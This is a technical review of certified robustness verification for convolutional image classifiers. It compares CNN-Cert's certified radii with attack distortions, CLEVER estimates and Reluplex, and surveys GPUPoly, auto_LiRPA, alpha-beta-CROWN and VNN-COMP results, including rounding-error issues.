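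Convolutional layers resemble this example because each neuron takes input from only a few pixels. That probably explains why CNN-Cert's radius on the four-layer convolutional network is 33% of the attack's distortion in l-infinity but 6% in l2 and 2% in l1. In the two-layer fully connected network, where every pixel feeds every neuron, the radius is 43%, 42% and 34% of the attack's distortion, respectively.

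The weight-norm bound is somewhat loose at each layer, and this looseness multiplies across layers. By the third layer, CNN-Cert certifies larger radii in every norm. Since the product of weight norms takes almost no compute, a user with a shallow network can compute both radii and keep the larger.

### The distance to the exact answer

Reluplex could find the minimum distortion on only one network, the fully connected one with two layers of 20 neurons, and only in the l-infinity norm. The averages for that network are:

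| Quantity | l-infinity distortion |
|---|---|
| Certified by Fast-Lin | 0.0365 |
| Certified by CNN-Cert | 0.0371 |
| Certified by Dual-LP | 0.0372 |
| Estimated by CLEVER | 0.0526 |
| Exact minimum, from Reluplex | 0.0830 |
| Found by attack | 0.0871 |

CNN-Cert's certified radius is 45% of the exact minimum distortion, similar to the 40% that Weng and colleagues got with Fast-Lin on a network of this size. Better lines would barely increase the radius, since the linear program in effect chooses the best combination of lower lines and adds only 0.0001. Most of the remaining gap must come from relaxing each ReLU separately, which allows combinations of neuron outputs that no single image can produce. The choice of lines still matters in the l2 norm, where Dual-LP's radius is 18% larger than CNN-Cert's.

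For the larger networks, the exact minimum adversarial distortion is unknown. It lies between the certified radius and the attack's distortion, which are far apart. On the eight-layer MNIST network with 20 filters, they differ by a factor of 12.

### What attacks and CLEVER can show

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the radius any verifier can certify. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded at an average l-infinity distortion of 0.0153, so a better verifier could increase the certified radius of 0.0035 by at most a factor of 4.4. On the small network above, the attack's distortion was within 5% of the exact minimum, but there is no such comparison for the deeper networks.

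CLEVER instead estimates a lower bound. It uses the local Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the margin between two classes can change near the image. If the margin is 2 and L is 10, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can bring the margin to zero. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that L equals the largest norm of the margin's gradient. Finding that maximum exactly is hard, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, computes the gradient at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from the largest sampled norms.

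If the sample misses a steep region, L comes out too small and the score too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave an example where the sample almost always misses the steep regions. He put a function in front of an ordinary network that rounds every input up to the next of 255 steps. The images hardly change and the network stays as fragile as before, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so he also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. By narrowing the ramps, he could make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient as small as he liked.

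*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's raw outputs, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated final layer, and that many random samples are likely to fall outside a small region with masked gradients. It acknowledges that layers without a usable gradient, such as rounding, remain a concern. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem of the narrow ramps either. A linear relaxation can easily bound the staircase, because the rounded value always lies between the parallel lines x and x + 1/255.

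The networks in the CNN-Cert experiments had no such defence, and on the purely convolutional ones CLEVER's averages all lie between the certified radius and the attack's distortion. On the residual networks, its averages could exceed the attack's distortion. Boopathy and colleagues describe CLEVER and the attacks as close to Reluplex on the small network. The attack's result is close, but CLEVER's 0.0526 is 37% below the exact value that Reluplex gives. An estimated lower bound may well fall that far short, but a user cannot tell from the score whether it is too low or too high.

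### What the radii mean in pixels

The size of a radius depends on how the program scales its pixels. Carlini (2016), in *setup_mnist.py*, a script that loads MNIST images, divides each grey level from 0 to 255 by 255 and subtracts 0.5, so black and white are 1 apart. The CNN-Cert code imports its images from a module with the same name. If it uses the same scaling for all its data, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039:

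| Network | l-infinity radius | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0491 | 12.5 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.0147 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 5 filters | 0.0070 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 0.0042 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 0.0024 | 0.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

For the best MNIST network, the certificate covers any change of up to 12 grey levels at every pixel at once, which is faint but can be visible on a plain background. On five of the eight CIFAR-10 networks, the average radius is below one grey level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so a certificate that small covers no other image that such a file could contain, only changes made after the program has converted the pixels to decimals.

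The other norms allow larger changes to fewer pixels. The four-layer MNIST network's l2 radius of 0.1793 permits a change of 46 grey levels in one pixel, or 1.6 levels in each of the 784 pixels. Its l1 radius of 0.3363 permits a change of 86 levels in one pixel, so the certificate does not cover turning a pixel from black to white.

The certified radii are small partly because these networks are fragile. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks succeeded with average changes of about four to six grey levels, which limits the radius any proof could certify. Networks trained to be certifiable do much better. Shi and colleagues proved that about a third of CIFAR-10 predictions stay correct under changes of up to eight levels.

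The Tiny ImageNet results barely narrow down the smallest change that can fool the network. CNN-Cert took an hour and a half per image to certify a radius of 0.0003, while the attack succeeded at an average of 0.4773, more than a thousand times as much. A change of 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so the attack needed changes almost large enough to erase the picture. The attack was probably poor, since attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks needed less than 0.025. CLEVER estimates 0.0056 for the same network, or 1.4 grey levels, but checking that estimate would require a better attack or a tighter proof.

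## How do current verifiers handle the same layers?

Current verifiers carry linear bounds back through convolutions and skip connections much as CNN-Cert does, but most run on graphics processors (GPUs). When a single pass fails to prove a prediction robust, the leading tools also adjust the slopes of the lines and split the problem into cases. These steps let them settle many questions about residual networks that one pass with fixed lines cannot.

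### What GPUPoly stores for each neuron

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, handles networks made of weighted sums and ReLUs. For each neuron it bounds, it stores the coefficients on an earlier layer as a small dense block that covers the neuron's dependence set and includes every channel of that layer. CNN-Cert's coefficient tensor has the same layout, with one small filter for every output position.

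GPUPoly finds the inputs that a block covers from the block's width W and the accumulated stride S. Both start at 1. Going back through a convolution with filter width f and stride s changes them to

W → (W − 1) · s + f and S → s · S.

For a neuron at position w, the block starts at position S · w of the earlier layer. For two layers of width 3 and stride 2, the block has width 7 and stride 4, which matches CNN-Cert's index rule. The printed formulas assume no padding, and Müller and colleagues say only that the extension to other padding modes is similar. CNN-Cert's rule includes the missing step of subtracting the accumulated padding from the starting position.

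DeepPoly's CPU version stores each nonzero coefficient with the index of its neuron, as a sparse matrix does. GPUPoly computes positions from the filter's indices instead, so it can treat the blocks as dense matrices, which GPUs multiply efficiently. If a layer's blocks do not all fit into the GPU's memory, GPUPoly processes them in groups. It uses full matrices only for fully connected layers.

At a residual block, GPUPoly propagates the coefficients back through each branch separately. It then aligns the two resulting patches and adds them neuron by neuron at the layer where the branches split, as in CNN-Cert's formula for A_res.

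CNN-Cert and GPUPoly therefore handle storage, strides and skip connections in the same way, but this does not show that GPUPoly was derived from CNN-Cert. Müller and colleagues base GPUPoly on DeepPoly and cite CNN-Cert only in lists of earlier verifiers.

### Skipping neurons that need no relaxation

CNN-Cert propagates the bounds of every neuron back to the image. GPUPoly first runs interval arithmetic forward through the network and skips the backward pass for any neuron whose range already lies on one side of zero, because that neuron needs no relaxation and a narrower range would not help. It also rechecks the ranges during the backward pass and drops neurons as soon as they meet this condition. Müller and colleagues guarantee the same result as the full computation.

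The savings depend heavily on how the network was trained. These are some of the results for l-infinity perturbations, where the candidates are the test images that the network classifies correctly:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Perturbation | Proved / candidates | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | ordinary | 8/255 | 8,885 / 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | certified | 8/255 | 2,838 / 4,615 | 4.54 ms |
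| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | on attacked images | 1/500 | 648 / 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | certified | 8/255 | 268 / 372 | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | certified | 8/255 | 229 / 356 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of neurons, but their median times differ by a factor of about 23,000. In the certified version, intervals that take little compute to calculate settle most neurons, so little backward substitution remains. The abstract's headline result, a proof for a 34-layer network in 34.5 milliseconds, comes from such a network, which classified only 356 of 1,000 test images correctly. A query can take orders of magnitude longer than the median when GPUPoly cannot stop early.

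On ConvSuper, a network trained ordinarily, without methods that make verification easier, GPUPoly took 266 milliseconds and the CPU version of DeepPoly took 271 seconds, about 1,000 times as long. The text of the GPUPoly paper gives 250 times as the largest speed-up on ordinarily trained networks, but the times in its table give speed-ups of about 900 to 1,900 times.

### Bounds on any computation graph

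CNN-Cert has a separate formula for each kind of block, so a new architecture requires a new derivation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind auto_LiRPA, notes that earlier programs also implemented linear bounds by hand, mostly for specific types of network. auto_LiRPA derives the bounds automatically from a network's computation graph, which records each operation and the results it uses. It gets this graph directly from a model written in PyTorch, a deep-learning library.

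Backward substitution on a graph starts with a coefficient of 1 on the output and visits the operations in reverse order. Each type of operation needs only a rule for passing coefficients to its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, the algorithm adds the coefficients they pass back before going further, so residual blocks need no special formula.

The perturbation can also apply to any node of the graph, not just the image, so a user could ask how far a layer's weights can change before a prediction changes.

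For convolutions, auto_LiRPA stores the coefficients in a compact form called "patches". According to its release notes, it added a memory-efficient GPU version of the backward bounds for convolutional layers in October 2020. Müller and colleagues report that standard dense methods ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons, and that the GPU version of CROWN they considered failed on most of their networks, though their comparison may have used a version from before the October release.

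### Choosing slopes by optimization

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the splitting verifier from the max-pooling comparisons, uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds. The "alpha" stands for the slopes of the lower ReLU lines. CNN-Cert sets each slope by a fixed rule, but any value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN improves the slopes within this range by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the lower bound. The bound is valid whenever the ascent stops.

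The two-pixel network from the first section shows what this can gain. Its margin is

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1,

and the image is (0.5, 0.5). Let a be the slope of the lower line for the first ReLU. For a between 0.5 and 1, the lower bound on the margin is

1 + a − ε(1 + 2a),

which stays positive for any ε below (1 + a)/(1 + 2a). CNN-Cert's adaptive slope of 1 gives a radius of 2/3. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.75, the same radius that linear programming found with both lower constraints. Below 0.5, the radius is (1 + a)/2 and falls again, so 0.5 is the best choice.

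In deeper networks, better slopes can also narrow the intermediate bounds. The tool optimizes the bounds on hidden layers and the output together, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A linear program with fixed intermediate bounds cannot make this improvement.

Every optimization step repeats the backward pass. The slopes also take up memory, because the best slope for one neuron's bound may be poor for another's, so each neuron may need its own set. In the four-layer MNIST network, separate slopes for each of the third convolution's outputs could require up to 302,500 values for the first layer of ReLUs alone. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* includes a setting that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which would reduce this to at most 3,380, but the optimizer could then no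 longer choose different slopes for each neuron's bound.

### Splitting into cases

No slope certifies the two-pixel network beyond 0.75, although its minimum distortion is 1. Splitting can close this gap. Suppose each pixel can move by up to 0.9, and the verifier considers the two states of the second ReLU separately:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, this ReLU returns 0. With a slope of 1 for the other ReLU, the margin is at least x₁ + x₂ + 1.
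- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, it returns x₁ − x₂. The margin is then at least (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 2x₂ + 1.

Both expressions are at least 0.2 over all allowed perturbations, so the margin is positive in either case. For a general ε, both minimums are 2 − 2ε, so two cases are enough to certify every radius below 1.

Each case also comes with a constraint that can tighten the bound. Suppose the verifier splits both ReLUs and considers the case in which the first is off and the second is on. The margin is now 1 − x₁ + x₂, which can fall to −0.8 if the pixels move freely. But the first ReLU is off only if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Adding x₁ + x₂ to the margin can therefore only lower it in this case, so

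g(x) ≥ (1 − x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 1 + 2x₂,

which is at least 0.2. Beta-CROWN, the method behind the other half of the tool's name, includes such constraints in the backward pass, each with an adjustable weight β. Here the weight is 1.

This procedure is called branch and bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses backward linear bounds for its bounding step, and many cases can run in parallel on a GPU. If a case remains unproved, the tool splits another neuron. Every split can double the number of cases, so the worst case is still exponential and hard problems still time out.

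Alpha-beta-CROWN has other techniques for hard problems. Cutting planes add constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU's state as a yes-or-no variable. In 2025 the developers added a method that discards the parts of a case that are already known to be safe and tightens the intermediate bounds using what remains.

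### Residual networks in the competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lose 150 for an incorrect answer. For an image classifier, an instance usually fixes the perturbation size and the tool checks whether the prediction can change, whereas CNN-Cert searches for a radius.

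Alpha-beta-CROWN won the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026, with 2,344.0 points in the regular track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

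One benchmark has two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both have eight residual blocks, one with 17 convolutional layers and the other with 19. There are 100 instances for each network, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 160 |
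| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 158 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 137 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 122 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 119 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 105 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 33 |

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove. CNN-Cert certifies the same radii as CROWN when both use the same lines, so a single pass of CNN-Cert would probably prove few or none of these instances. The 127 proofs are therefore a gain over fixed bounds, although the winning team selected the benchmark.

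SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that tries an attack, then CROWN, then optimized slopes, and never splits. It proved no instances on this benchmark, which suggests that optimized slopes alone were not enough, but it ran without a GPU and may have run out of time. On the fully connected networks of another benchmark, where splitting added much less, it proved 21 instances, compared with 25 for the best tools.

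Networks trained to be certifiable can also be hard to verify. A benchmark introduced in 2026 has 60 instances from six convolutional networks, with an average time limit of six minutes per instance. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 27, found counterexamples for 11 and left 22 unresolved. The benchmark's proposer chose many of the instances because the same tool had needed more than 100 seconds for them or had timed out after 1,000. Only 5% of all 60,000 test properties of the six networks timed out, so the benchmark makes typical certified networks look harder to verify than they are.

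### Max pooling and VGG-16

The competition also includes VGG-16, a photograph classifier with max pooling and 138 million parameters. The benchmark has 18 instances and a total time limit of six hours, or an average of 20 minutes each.

The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If one pixel changes, only a small patch of the first convolution's outputs can vary. The other outputs are constant, and a pooling window of constants needs no relaxation. If every input can change, the verifier needs bounds for whole layers. At this image size, a single coefficient tensor can take up more than 20 gigabytes, and the largest GPU available to the competitors has 24 gigabytes of memory. Proving robustness to a one-pixel change doesn't show that the same tool can handle a change to the whole image.

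These are the approaches of some tools and whether they entered the VGG-16 benchmark in 2026:

| Tool | Main approach | Entered VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | linear bounds, optimized slopes, splitting | yes |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, splitting | yes |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, splitting | yes |
| NNV, n2v and nnenum | star sets | yes |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | no |
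| Bright | linear bounds, splitting | no |

A zonotope describes a layer's possible values as a centre plus a sum of shared error terms, so it keeps some of the dependence between neurons. A star set is more flexible because it can also place linear constraints on those terms. Bright currently supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, so it does not support max pooling, and GPUPoly has no max-pooling layer either.

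A tool that enters the benchmark accepts max pooling, but its relaxation may not be tight. The tool descriptions in the competition reports do not give the pooling formulas. auto_LiRPA, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses, has offered optimized linear bounds for max pooling since July 2021. Tests of Ti-Lin in alpha-beta-CROWN suggest that better starting planes may still help.

### Rounding errors

CNN-Cert's proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of calculations. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order of additions can therefore change a network's scores, and rounding can push a computed lower bound slightly above the true one.

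GPUPoly protects against both problems. It replaces every coefficient with a small interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens its sums to cover any order in which the network might add its terms. Müller and colleagues say this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations. They cite work by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues showing that attackers can exploit verifiers without such protection.

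CNN-Cert's formulas don't account for rounding. Its search for the radius ends where the two score bounds are almost equal, so a tiny rounding error can make a failed proof look successful.

Rounding error usually has little effect on the radius. In the two-pixel network, the lower bound on the margin is 2 − 3ε, so an error of one millionth in the bound changes the radius by a third of a millionth. Errors of this size would not affect the averages in the CNN-Cert paper, which have four decimal places. A network with very large weights that nearly cancel could have much larger errors, as the example with 100,000,000 suggests. Strictly, a CNN-Cert radius is proven for the idealized network, and extending the proof to the program that actually runs would require outward rounding or a safety margin of proven size.

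Rounding has also affected the competition. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, checking whether each counterexample violated the property first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and these contradicted more claimed proofs. NNV's count of incorrect results rose from 0 to 19 and CORA's from 2 to 20.

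For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they recomputed its output with a fixed software version. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on numerical details. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for computations on a CPU, and they chose a machine with a GPU that year.

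### CNN-Cert's code and its use today

The public code for CNN-Cert is in an IBM repository on GitHub with 11 commits. IBM archived the repository on 22 July 2024, so it is read-only and will not get fixes unless IBM reopens it. Anyone can still download the code and copy it into a new project.

CNN-Cert did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition, and the 2026 report does not cite it among its 144 references. The alpha-beta-CROWN team traces its tool to CROWN, auto_LiRPA and several later methods, without mentioning CNN-Cert.

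Xiao and colleagues still used CNN-Cert to study max pooling in their 2024 and 2025 papers. The program suits such experiments because it already searches for radii in all three norms. The competition does not measure radii, so its results cannot replace this kind of comparison.
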